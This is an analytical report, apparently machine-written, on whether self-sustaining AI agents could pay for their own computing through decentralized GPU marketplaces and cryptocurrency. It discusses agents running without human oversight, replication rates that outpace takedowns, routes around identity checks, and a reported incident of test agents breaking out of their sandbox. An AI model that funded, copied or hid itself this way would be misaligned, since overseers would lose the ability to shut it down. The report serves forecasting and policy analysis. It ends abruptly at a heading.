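# Decentralized GPU markets and cryptocurrency payments as a source of compute for self-sustaining AI agents

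## What a self-sustaining agent would have to buy

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads web pages, writes and runs code, sends messages, and chooses each step based on the last one. People already leave such agents running for long stretches, and somebody with a bank account nearly always pays for the computers. A self-sustaining agent would earn at least enough to cover its operating costs and pay the bills itself.

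Such an agent would need both customers and suppliers of computing power. The large cloud companies normally tie an account to a person or company and to a bank card. Other sellers are reputed to have looser account requirements. Some run marketplaces where strangers rent out their graphics chips, some are networks that pay suppliers in their own cryptocurrency, and some are hosting firms that accept cryptocurrency. Whether an agent could sustain itself on their services depends on their hardware, prices and rules, and on the kind of agent.

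### Two kinds of agent

Every agent depends on a model, which consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "inference" to mean running a finished model to generate an output from an input. For a large model, inference requires graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that now do the parallel arithmetic of AI. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that feeds text to the model, stores notes and operates tools, and it can run on a small server.

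An API-dependent agent rents only that small server. Another company runs the model, and the agent sends it requests over an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. The agent needs no GPU of its own and can use the strongest commercial models. But it depends on a second supplier, the model company, which can cut off its access to the model by closing its account.

A self-hosting agent runs its own copy of the model on GPUs that it rents or owns. It therefore needs the model's weights and far more hardware, with enough fast memory to hold those weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control, so a self-hosting agent built on a closed model would need a stolen copy.

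An agent depends on whoever controls the computers that hold its weights, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary on the incident, points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents did not copy them or try to obtain other machines, and OpenAI could have cut the power as a last resort.

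"Replication" means different things for the two kinds of agent. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating when it deploys a working replica, weights included, on other machines without human supervision. An API-dependent agent that copies its program and passwords to a second server doesn't meet that definition, because it hasn't copied the model's weights, but it would still be harder to switch off. A forecaster who reads that an agent "replicated" or "paid for its own computer" needs to know which purchase the agent made, because buying a small server is little evidence of access to a rack of GPUs.

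### Why a rented computer leads back to a person

Sellers identify customers through "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which range from confirming an e-mail address to requiring a passport and company papers. A seller that asks for very little may still learn a good deal from a card payment, because a bank has already identified the cardholder. An agent can use its developer's card and account, but then the developer can close the account, and investigators can trace the agent to the developer.

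An agent cannot easily get a payment card of its own. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that software has great difficulty with ordinary banking because it has no identity as a natural person. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) attribute the same difficulty to conventional financial infrastructure, which is built for human owners.

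Cryptocurrency removes this obstacle. A wallet is a cryptographic key pair that controls funds on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Software can generate the keys instantly, and whoever holds them can spend the money. Allen and colleagues list the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. A stablecoin is probably the most convenient coin for paying rent. Its issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed price, usually one US dollar, so a month's savings should hold their value until the bill arrives.

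A cryptocurrency wallet alone does not guarantee an agent access to compute. The seller may require identification regardless of how the customer pays, and whoever operates the server can still switch it off. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet under the blockchain's own rules. This is true of the keys, but it leaves out the companies that the wallet's funds may depend on, such as a stablecoin issuer.

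Others would give the agent an identity instead. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents digital identities independent of any human operator and reputations based on a verifiable record of past work. Hyperdimensional also proposes identifiers for agents without owners, so that sellers could refuse the criminal ones, and adds that an anonymous Amazon Web Services account with access to large-scale computing should probably not be possible. Neither proposal gives an agent a way to satisfy a seller that asks for a passport today.

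### Levels, break-even and persistence

Qu, Zhao and their co-authors Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song, of the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, published their position paper in April 2026. It reports no experiments, but its definitions are useful because they break a vague prospect into conditions that can be checked separately. The paper defines a "self-sovereign agent" as one that operates without human oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when its environment changes. It describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

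| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computers and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds its own funds, buys its own services and covers its costs | The host or the holder of an identity-gated account shuts it down, whatever its balance |
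| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines and resumes there with its keys, policies and memory | Changes in platform rules, defences or markets that it cannot adapt to |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single company or administrator |

A self-sustaining agent is one that has reached Level 2. It need not be able to copy itself, and a single court order or an annoyed hosting company might finish it. The threshold for Level 2 is a break-even condition:

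$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side of the formula is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right side is its costs over the same period: inference, outside tools, server and storage rental, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and money wasted on failures and retries. Qu and colleagues list model calls under inference and model APIs again under tools, so anyone who fills in the formula must be careful not to count them twice.

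MiniMax, a model developer, reports that its M2.5 model can run continuously for about a dollar an hour in certain configurations, or $168 a week. A developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had earned about $200 in one week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with those earnings and costs would have about $32 left for everything else that week. But the numbers come from different systems, both are self-reported, and one good week of mass-produced blog posts is weak evidence that an agent could earn as much the next week. Actual GPU rents may also differ from MiniMax's figure.

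The condition also affects the two kinds of agent differently. Most of an API-dependent agent's costs rise and fall with its work, and in a slow week it can sit idle for the price of a small server. A self-hosting agent pays for its GPUs by the hour, busy or not. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-sufficiency is too hard by saying that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. This is more plausible for an API-dependent agent, because a self-hosting agent that gives up its GPUs to save money has to find machines again later and keep its program running somewhere in the meantime.

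Breaking even on average is not quite enough either. Revenue arrives unevenly, so an agent that would have covered its costs over a year can still run out of money partway through. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-sustaining agent to hold reserves. But reserves can make it unclear whether an agent is self-sustaining. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a design for an agent that would carry out a dead person's wishes and pay for its computing from an endowment, spending no more than the yield. It would pay its own bills, but a human sponsor would have supplied the capital.

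Level 3 adds a persistence condition, under which new copies must start faster than others shut copies down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Qu and colleagues do not say whether these rates apply to each copy or to the whole family of copies. If they apply to each copy, and each copy starts others and gets shut down independently, a textbook result gives the chance that a family starting with *n* copies eventually dies out as (λ<sub>takedown</sub>/λ<sub>spawn</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. When copies start twice as fast as they are shut down, a family that starts with one copy dies out half the time, and a family that starts with ten dies out about once in a thousand times.

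This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the copies are independent. Copies that rent from one hosting company, or buy answers from one model service, can all go down at once. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could shut down copies that share a wallet by withdrawing the money. Copying also requires a surplus, since an agent that only breaks even can't afford to rent a second machine. An API-dependent agent needs a small server for the second copy, while a self-hosting agent needs another set of GPUs and must load the whole model onto them again.

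The paper behind this framework calls self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, mainly because the parts exist: wallets, cloud services that a program can order from, paid online work, and automated software updates. It acknowledges that these parts may not work in sequence, and cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects in which a leading agent delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time. That result is a weak guide to the models of late 2026. The paper also acknowledges that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when it appeared, although a few developers had tried partial versions.

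The paper argues that cloud companies and governments can affect how common such agents are but cannot determine whether any exist. That may well be right, but policymakers mostly want to know how common the agents will be, and that depends heavily on the sellers. Hyperdimensional, which regards self-sovereign agents as inevitable, also treats the cost of computing as the only natural limit on their numbers.

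Sandboxed replication tests usually leave out real sign-up and payment, so evidence about real sellers must come from other sources. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 on tasks that include passing identity checks and buying cloud computing. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but AISI cautions that the tasks simplify the real actions.

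### The sellers

Five kinds of seller matter for the comparison.

| Seller | What it sells | Who supplies the machines | Which agent could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream cloud | Servers, GPUs and often model answers | The cloud company | Either kind |
| Company-run GPU marketplace | GPU time | Many independent owners, while one company runs the accounts and payments | Mainly self-hosting |
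| Token network | GPU time or model answers | Independent owners, whom the network pays partly or wholly in its own cryptocurrency | Either kind |
| Crypto-paid host | Servers, sometimes with GPUs | A hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency | Mainly API-dependent |
| Model service that takes cryptocurrency | Model answers | The service itself, or firms from which it buys | API-dependent |

The boundaries are unclear, and the terminology adds to the confusion. "Permissionless" means that anyone who follows the protocol can join without an operator's approval, but a network can be permissionless for GPU suppliers while still requiring customers to register with a company. Accepting cryptocurrency and skipping the identity check are also separate choices for a seller.

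Hu and Long use "permissionless compute" to mean computing that anyone, even a program on a blockchain, can buy without an account or the consent of a company or jurisdiction. They hold that it already exists, and cite two examples. One is Venice.ai, which they describe as selling answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency without accounts. The other is Phala, a network whose machines run code in hardware-protected areas that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. They conclude that an agent can buy its own inference today.

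If Venice.ai does accept cryptocurrency, an agent that relies on an API can buy model access there, but it still needs a server. Venice.ai doesn't help a self-hosting agent, which needs GPU time, not answers from a model. The source for this claim is a speculative design project that names these services without measuring how much they could supply or on what terms. Qu and colleagues name two more model services that take cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, with similarly little evidence.

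Allen and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the whole sector. They repeat a complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and they find that mainstream AI has yet to adopt decentralized infrastructure in any significant way. They also ask for direct cost comparisons with centralized providers, since the industry has mostly focused on showing that decentralized training of large models is possible.

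## How a GPU marketplace matches, runs and settles a job

Every GPU marketplace follows roughly the same steps. An owner lists a machine, a renter describes what it needs, and they agree on a price. The renter's software then runs on the owner's hardware, and the renter pays until either side ends the job. Akash records orders and payments on its own blockchain, where independent providers bid for each job, whereas Vast.ai is a company that runs the listings, accounts and billing itself.

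On both, renters normally supply their software as a container, which bundles a program with the other software it needs to run on an unfamiliar machine.

### Akash: an auction on a blockchain

An Akash provider joins by sending a transaction to the blockchain and needs no one's approval. It publishes its capacity and attributes, such as location and GPU model, and runs software that watches for orders. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, providers lock up tokens as collateral only while they have bids or leases open.

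The renter writes a file specifying the container to run, the hardware it needs and the most it will pay. The renter then posts the request with a deposit of at least about $5, which opens an order for about five minutes. Bids typically arrive within 30 seconds to two minutes, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. The protocol can reject a request that is malformed or lacks the deposit, but the process includes no review of the renter's identity.

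The provider is the first party with real discretion, and Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* describes the program that makes its decision. The program compares the order with the provider's attributes, reserves the necessary capacity, and calculates a price from fixed rates or a script the provider has written. Each bid requires a refundable deposit of 0.5 AKT, the network's own token, to discourage providers from flooding the market with bids.

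A provider can also keep a whitelist of wallets and bid only on their orders. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024) treats the whitelist as a crude way to reserve capacity for a known customer. A renter who isn't on the list gets no bid from that provider, and would struggle to tell whether the cause was the whitelist, a shortage of GPUs or a price set too low.

The renter picks a bid, not necessarily the cheapest, and this creates a lease at a fixed price. The renter then sends the provider the manifest, the detailed instructions for starting the containers, which never go on the blockchain. The provider therefore bids on a quantity of hardware and learns what the job is only after winning it. If it objects, it has to end the lease. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024), a draft plan with a target date of December 2026, proposes software that would check jobs against a community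 database of offensive applications, though a database of known applications might well miss an agent's own code.

The renter pays from an escrow account, which holds their deposit under the blockchain's rules. Akash adds a block about every six seconds and prices leases per block. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that moving tokens that often for every lease would be too slow, so the escrow account tracks what the renter owes and the provider withdraws it later. At one cent per block, a lease would cost $6 an hour (600 blocks) or $144 a day, and the minimum deposit would last 50 minutes.

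When the escrow runs out, the containers stop immediately, and Akash sends no automatic warning. A program can easily check its own balance, but a self-hosting agent that keeps little in escrow could still go offline if a customer pays it an hour late. This is a good reason for such agents to hold reserves, as Qu and colleagues expect them to.

The renter can close a lease at any time and get the unspent deposit back. Until recently, a provider could end a lease only without notice. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, completed in June 2026, lets the two sides agree on a notice period of one hour to 30 days when the provider bids. The provider then cannot close the lease on the blockchain until the period has passed, and the renter keeps paying the full rate in the meantime. Notice is optional, though, and a renter that requires it will get no bids from providers that don't offer it.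 A notice period also doesn't protect a renter that runs out of money, or one whose machine is unplugged by its owner.

### Burning and minting the payment

Since 23 March 2026, Akash has priced leases in ACT, a credit worth about one dollar, under a system called burn-and-mint. According to Akash Network, a renter's payment is used to buy AKT on the open market, which is then destroyed ("burned") to create ACT. The ACT is eventually converted into newly created AKT at that day's market price. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* describes this conversion as automatic at settlement, but the current documentation says providers receive ACT and convert it themselves.

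The purpose is to give both sides a stable price while keeping demand for the token. For a purchase worth *V* dollars, with AKT at price *p*<sub>in</sub> when the renter pays and *p*<sub>out</sub> when the provider cashes out, the number of AKT in existence changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{V}{p_{\text{out}}} - \frac{V}{p_{\text{in}}}$$

Suppose a renter spends $100 when AKT costs $1.00, which burns 100 AKT. If the price rises to $1.25 before the provider cashes out, the network creates 80 AKT and the supply shrinks by 20. If the price falls to $0.80, the network creates 125 AKT and the supply grows by 25. The renter and provider both deal in dollars, so AKT holders absorb the effect of the price change.

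A large enough fall in the price would strain the system, so it has a circuit breaker, which Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* describes as protection during extreme market conditions. While the breaker is active, nobody can create new ACT. Renters can still add AKT to existing leases to keep them running, but an agent without ACT would probably have to wait before starting a new lease.

Render, a network that began as a market for rendering 3D images, also burns tokens when customers pay. But it pays suppliers with new tokens, issued on a schedule and divided according to work done, rather than by converting each customer's payment. A Render supplier can therefore earn more or less than customers spent.

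### Vast.ai: a company in the middle

Vast.ai's hosts range from people with one gaming PC to certified data centres. A host opens a separate hosting account, accepts a hosting agreement, installs the company's software and lists the machine. The listing states a price, the minimum number of GPUs a renter may take, and an end date. The renter searches the offers and accepts one, creating a contract that fixes the price, hardware and end date. If the host later raises its price from $2.00 to $2.50 per GPU-hour, the existing renter still pays $2.00 until the contract ends.

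On Vast.ai, renters bid against one another for interruptible rentals. The highest bidder's job runs, the others pause, and a renter who pays the full on-demand price displaces them all. This suits batch jobs that can wait. A self-hosting agent that runs entirely on one interruptible machine couldn't raise its bid after being outbid, because it would be paused too.

Vast.ai's hosts have less say over individual renters than Akash's providers do. A host makes a standing offer, which a renter can accept without further approval from the host. Withdrawing the offer stops new rentals but leaves existing contracts in force. A host could still disconnect the machine, but that would mean a lower reliability score and a breach of its agreement with the company.

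Vast.ai can refuse or close an account at any point. According to a reply on the company's behalf in *Vast.ai*, an old thread on the fast.ai forum, it is a Delaware corporation that processes card payments through Stripe. Renters who pay by card therefore also need Stripe's approval. Renters pay Vast.ai, which pays the hosts, so both sides rely on the company's records, whereas an Akash user could inspect the escrow.

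On any marketplace, a machine's owner may rely on someone else's building or network, and must then meet that supplier's terms. SolidVPS, a small hosting company, forwards complaints from its upstream provider to the customer and automatically suspends the server if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, according to its help page *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim*. An Akash provider that rents its machines on such terms could lose the hardware while the lease still appears active on the blockchain.

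### Clusters and posted prices

Akash and Vast.ai normally match a job with one owner's machines. io.net can combine GPUs from several owners into a cluster and run one job across it. This gives the renter more hardware to choose from, but the renter relies on io.net to assemble the cluster and on several owners to stay online. A failure at any of them can interrupt the job.

A marketplace can also set prices itself instead of relying on bids or individual sellers. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (Zang and Andrade, 2025) argues that auctions are slow and tend to exclude small suppliers, and proposes posting one price per period for each class of hardware. The price depends on the load, which is the number of jobs divided by the number of providers willing to work at a preset floor price. With 100 such providers and 80 jobs, everyone pays the floor price. With 200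 jobs, the load is 2 and the price rises above the floor, which draws in providers with higher costs. Each further increase in load raises the price by less.

A separate procedure then assigns each job to the cheapest provider available for long enough. It bases the provider's payment on the competing offers, so under the paper's assumptions the provider gains nothing by exaggerating its costs. Zang and Andrade prove that these assignments achieve at least half the value of the best possible matching, even if jobs arrive in the worst order. Both worked at Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in such markets, when they wrote the paper.

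The proofs rely on strong assumptions. They assume that idle hardware has no value outside the market, although an owner could list the same GPU on several marketplaces. The price analysis also assumes that providers report their hardware class honestly.

### What "permissionless" covers

Akash Network has proposed a rating system for providers whose lowest tier is called "Permissionless", a word that here describes only how easily someone can start selling. The tier covers providers that have registered and respond when contacted, but whose claims nobody has checked.

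The Akash protocol is permissionless for renters in the narrow sense that it accepts orders from a funded wallet without checking who holds it. But a renter who posts an order has no claim on anyone's hardware, because each provider decides whether to bid.

Many renters also never deal with the protocol directly. They use the Akash Console, a website with its own terms of service, which can take card payments and manage a wallet for the customer. The number of card-paying users has grown significantly since launch, according to Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap*. The company that runs the Console can refuse renters even if the protocol would allow them. The Console's "bid screening" feature checks whether providers have spare capacity and does not vet renters.

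Even when the market is open to anyone, GPU suppliers may have to deal with a company. Akash's Homenode programme, which invites people to rent out their home GPUs, requires them to accept terms of service that include individual arbitration.

Vast.ai does not claim to be permissionless, yet anyone with a suitable machine can easily start selling there. A forecaster should therefore ask of any "permissionless" network whether a renter turned away by its website could still get a machine. A renter could do so on Akash if some provider bids, but not on Vast.ai, where the company's refusal is final.

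### Proving that a stranger did the work

Escrow ensures that the renter's money is available, but doesn't verify that the provider earned it. An Akash lease costs the same per block whether the container works properly or sits idle. A renter who can log in and measure the machine's speed will soon notice a problem, and can close the lease after losing a few dollars. Checking is harder when the renter sees only a finished result, such as a trained model, and would have to repeat the whole job to verify it.

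Even the hardware is hard to verify remotely, because its owner controls the machine that reports it. Akash Network's rating proposal lists ways to fake a hardware inventory, along with possible defences.

| How an owner could fake the inventory | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Feed the reporting program false answers through a substituted software library | A program with its system libraries built in |
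| Replace the system files that describe the hardware | Reading the hardware directly |
| Alter the operating system or the firmware | Comparing several sources, then measuring real performance |
| Run everything in a virtual machine that imitates better hardware | Probes for virtual machines, performance tests, hardware attestation |
| Promise the same GPUs to several renters | Tests while other renters are using the machine |

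Performance tests are the most robust of these for ordinary hardware. A machine without eight A100 GPUs can't match the speed of eight A100s for long, even if its software reports that it has them. But a test shows only what the machine could do when it was tested, and an owner who recognises the auditor may give it better service than paying customers get.

**Repeating the computation** is the most direct check on the work. Two providers run the same job and the renter compares the results. Honest providers can get different results because computers round numbers and different GPUs may add them in different orders. Zang and Andrade therefore use software that fixes the order of operations, so that different machines produce identical results. They settle disputes through refereed delegation, in which each provider publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of its intermediate results. If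 the final fingerprints differ, the two providers compare earlier ones, halving the range of steps each time. In a job of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step on which they differ, and a referee repeats only that step.

This keeps the cost of a dispute low, but the renter still pays for the job twice, which could cancel out the savings from using a marketplace. The method also fails if one owner secretly runs both machines and submits the same false answer from each, a real danger in a network where anyone can register as often as they like.

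**Staking with penalties** lets a network check fewer jobs. A provider puts up a stake, and loses it if a spot check catches it cheating. If faking a job gains the provider *g* dollars, and the network checks a random share *q* of jobs, a stake of *S* dollars makes cheating unprofitable on average when

$$S > \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

If a provider could save the full $144 by faking a day-long job of that value, the stake needed to deter it must exceed $1,296 when the network checks one job in ten, and $14,256 when it checks one in a hundred. Large stakes keep out the small suppliers that these markets are meant to attract. Someone must also judge whether a wrong answer was due to fraud or a fault. Akash's refundable bid deposit does not serve as such a stake. The rating proposal would require providers in its upper tiers to post a forfeitable bond sized to their capacity.

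**Reputation** systems are simpler. An Akash renter can restrict an order to providers whose attributes a chosen auditor has signed, and anyone on the network may act as an auditor. According to the rating proposal, this depends on too few human auditors and gives renters only a yes-or-no answer. Vast.ai publishes reliability scores and marks some machines as verified. *Understanding Verification*, from the company's documentation, attributes that mark to proprietary algorithms that also respond to supply and demand, so a machine may lack it for reasons unrelated to its quality. A host with a high uptime score could still read the renter's data.

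**Trusted execution environments**, hardware-protected areas like those Phala uses, address that last problem. They keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only for computation, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. Although the machine's owner could still switch it off, this protection would matter a great deal to a self-hosting agent, because the owner of an ordinary machine can read everything in its memory, including the keys to the agent's wallet.

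Akash supports trusted execution environments (TEEs) on suitable AMD and Intel processors, optionally with an NVIDIA GPU. Only providers with the right hardware can bid on jobs that require a TEE. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support* still labels the feature experimental.

The guarantee also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with such access and about $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys and forge attestations. Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the scope of their protections. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain on this technology, concludes that an attestation also needs a guarantee about who has custody of the hardware. A guarded data centre can offer that guarantee more credibly than an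 anonymous supplier with a server at home.

Spreading the work across more owners doesn't solve this. The essay points out that one honest operator among several is enough to reveal a wrong answer, but every operator that holds a secret could leak it. An agent that ran copies on three strangers' machines could compare their outputs, but each stranger would have a chance to take its wallet keys.

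## How many GPUs are for rent, and at what price

Published counts of the GPUs on these markets range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand, partly because they use different definitions. Claimed GPUs are those that an owner or a network reports having. Verified GPUs have passed a test to confirm that they exist and match their description. Online GPUs are connected to the network at a given moment, although many may be busy. A GPU is free to rent only if it is idle and its owner will accept the renter's job at the price offered. Agents need GPUs that are free to rent, and these are the hardest of the four for outsiders to count.

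### Large claims and small counts

io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, according to TXID News, which adds that io.net's utilization remains opaque. Since io.net is vouching for its own suppliers, an outsider should treat this as a claimed number. The article is also a weak source. It gives Akash roughly 18,000 active leases on any given day, whereas the research firm Messari counted an average of 583 in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*.

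io.net's count has been badly wrong before. In April 2024 attackers altered the device records behind it, and people had also registered large numbers of GPUs that did not exist in the hope of collecting token rewards. The number of connected GPUs collapsed when io.net tightened its checks, though some of those that vanished were real machines whose owners had not yet updated their software.

Rewarding owners just for being connected gives them a reason to report GPUs they don't have. Owners who earn money only from rentals gain less by faking, because a renter can soon tell that the hardware is missing. Akash pays its ordinary providers for leases and publishes its capacity, so its figures are more informative than io.net's. However, they can't be used to estimate capacity on Vast.ai or the token networks Render, Aethir and Nosana, which have their own suppliers.

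| Period | Who counted | GPUs online | In use | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Akash's dashboard | 645 | 427 | 218 |
| Last quarter of 2025, average | Calculated from Messari's percentage changes | about 786 | about 197 | about 589 |
| First quarter of 2026, average | Messari | 334 | 84 | 250 |
| 23 June 2026 | Akash's console | 249 | 119 | 130 |

The 2024 figures come from an old copy of Akash's provider page, and the June figures come from indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog that quotes the console. Use rose between the last two rows while the number of GPUs fell. The network had 61 providers in June, with an average of about four GPUs each.

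Akash's dashboard used "available" to mean idle GPUs, but TokenPost uses it for all 334 GPUs online. AMBCrypto reported 217 GPUs "available" in May 2026, which could mean either. If 217 GPUs were idle, Akash had far more idle GPUs in May than in June, but if 217 was the total online, the network was growing.

Utilization rates are even harder to compare. TokenPost gives Akash's as 33.7% for the first quarter, but dividing the averages, 84 by 334, gives only 25%. Messari may have averaged daily rates instead. Akash's review of 2025 reported average utilization of 60%, and more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed", but did not make clear whether they were all online at once. A governance proposal quoted by indiebuidl projected 80–100% utilization in mid-2026, but only for GPUs in one managed programme. Applying that rate to the whole network would understate how many GPUs were left to rent, since about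 half were idle.

Revenue is a rough check on the counts. According to the same proposal, the network grossed about $4,950 a day in May 2026. 119 busy GPUs would bring in about $4,770 a day at $1.67 an hour each, the November price of an 80 GB A100 on Akash. The dates and hardware don't match exactly, but the similar figures make it unlikely that thousands of rented GPUs are missing from the counts.

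### Idle does not mean available

A GPU that a dashboard shows as idle may still be unavailable to rent. Nanos, Nishball and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, report in *Akash Network* that they tried to rent GPUs on Akash when it listed 64 active providers. They could not get an H100 or an H200, two of the data-centre chips most used for AI. They then asked for an AMD MI100 and for consumer cards, and gave up after waiting a few hours for a bid on an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads".

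The review is undated and describes one attempt by one team. The provider count is close to the average of 63 that Messari reported for the last quarter of 2025, when the network probably had several hundred idle GPUs. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the GPUs were unavailable or the providers had chosen not to bid, which is true of any Akash order that gets no bids.

Even a company that owns all its GPUs cannot use them all. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) cites a six-month study of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba. Some sat idle because they were scattered across machines, lacked processors to go with them, or were in the wrong part of the network for the job. These problems and safety reserves meant that Alibaba could allocate only 68% of its GPUs until it introduced a system for lending out the spare ones.

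Alibaba's GPU fleet is more than 600 times the size of Akash's in June 2026, although it serves a whole corporation. Akash's 249 GPUs would fit into 32 standard eight-GPU servers, while a large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Gaming cards and data-centre cards

Most of the kinds of GPU listed on Akash have too little memory to hold a large model alone. Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* had prices for 25 kinds on 25 November 2026. Four had 80 GB of memory or more, and 17 had 24 GB or less. The smallest was a GTX 1050 with 2 GB, priced at two cents an hour. The network may have many cards of one kind and only one of another. Akash also lists newer data-centre chips, such as the B200 and B300, without a price and invites customers to request access.

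The more powerful cards came largely through subsidies. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, had brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs through incentive programmes, according to a governance proposal published by Polkachu. Under the proposal, the network's community fund would pay to extend contracts on H100s, H200s and A100s to prevent "a drop in network capacity". TokenPost reports that capacity then fell 57.5% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. It doesn't give a reason, but expiring contracts could explain the drop.

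If so, the supply of large GPUs on this supposedly decentralized market depends on one company's contracts and a vote by token holders. Under the later programme that indiebuidl describes, Overclock Labs would take 10% of the revenue from short-term rentals as a management fee and pass the rest to the community fund. These GPUs would be easier for an authority to find than ones spread among unrelated owners.

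Akash gives a more positive account of the period. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) says large clouds were rationing capacity and building waiting lists while Akash was already running. Akash's new leases rose 27% from the previous quarter, but its lease revenue fell 45%, to $253,250. Revenue per new lease dropped from about $13 to about $6, so renters were mostly starting small or short jobs.

Gaming cards may fill part of the gap. On 25 February, Akash (2026) opened early access to Homenode, its programme for home GPUs, with the RTX 4090 and 5090, and invited owners of old mining equipment. This could add many GPUs to the total without replacing the lost H100s, because a 4090 has 24 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB.

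### From nominal to deliverable compute

Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai propose a measure that would account for such differences. Their October 2026 paper is about D-PIN, a network of computers spread across buildings. The measure starts by scoring each chip's specifications against those of an H100, which scores 1. Arithmetic speed makes up 35% of the score, memory bandwidth 25%, memory size 20%, the speed of links to other chips 15%, and energy efficiency 5%. An RTX 4090 scores roughly 0.25 on Nvidia's published specifications, so a thousand of them would count as about 250 H100s.

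The nominal score is then reduced for everything that prevents a customer from using it:

$$S_{\text{deliverable}} = \eta \times \delta_T \times \delta_F \times (1-\delta_L) \times S_{\text{nominal}}$$

Here η is the share of capacity left after the time chips spend exchanging data. The next two δ factors account for heat-related slowdowns and for faults, and δ<sub>L</sub> is the share of the machine that other jobs are already using. All but η can change from minute to minute. A specification sheet is fixed, so a formula based on it alone can't capture these losses.

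A machine that joins the network first gets a value of η according to how its GPUs are connected.

| Connection between GPUs | Initial value of η | Eight H100s count as |
|---|---|---|
| Fast direct links between all eight | 0.95 | 7.60 |
| Direct links in a ring | 0.88 | 7.04 |
| The server's ordinary expansion slots (PCIe) | 0.75 | 6.00 |
| The public internet | 0.50 | 4.00 |

If the first machine also loses 10% of its speed to heat and is 20% occupied, it can deliver about 5.5 H100s' worth of work (7.60 × 0.9 × 0.8), although its owner could truthfully advertise eight.

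The value of η for the public internet looks far too generous for GPUs in people's homes. Li and colleagues derive η from the roofline model, in which a group of chips can run no faster than its links can deliver data. Eight H100s connected at 900 GB a second stay fully busy only if a job does at least 1,923 arithmetic operations for every byte the chips exchange. A home connection of one gigabit a second carries 0.125 GB a second, or 7,200 times less, so the same chips would need nearly 14 million operations per byte. Very few ways of splitting one model across machines come close to that. Separate jobs that never exchange data would not be slowed in this way, which may be why any single value for the internet will mislead.

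The same hardware can deliver quite different amounts of compute depending on the software it runs. On a server with eight H100s, for example, the links reached 40% of their theoretical speed for 1 MB messages and 93% for 2 GB messages. D-PIN therefore corrects the initial value with measurements.

The validation covers only ten servers with 80 GPUs at one site in Shanghai, and none of the servers has the H100s used for those link measurements. The servers scored a total of 59.5 units, so they could deliver at most 42,840 unit-hours in a 30-day month. D-PIN billed about 33,000, which matches its recorded utilization of 78%. According to the company's own records, then, D-PIN did not bill for more than its machines could supply, but this doesn't establish that customers received the compute they paid for.

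For some chips, Li and colleagues publish a calibrated score that nobody can reproduce from the specification sheet. It differs from the specification-based score by about 10% for the H200 and 74% for AMD's MI300X. They take this as evidence that specification sheets are a poor guide to real performance, which is plausible, but a faulty calibration would produce the same gap. The paper also proposes random checks, with penalties for owners who exaggerate, but a test on ten servers at one site can't establish whether those checks would work with thousands of unknown owners.

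Akash's count of online GPUs has a similar weakness. Until the proposed rating system is running, most of the information about those GPUs comes from their owners and is not independently verified.

### Prices by the hour

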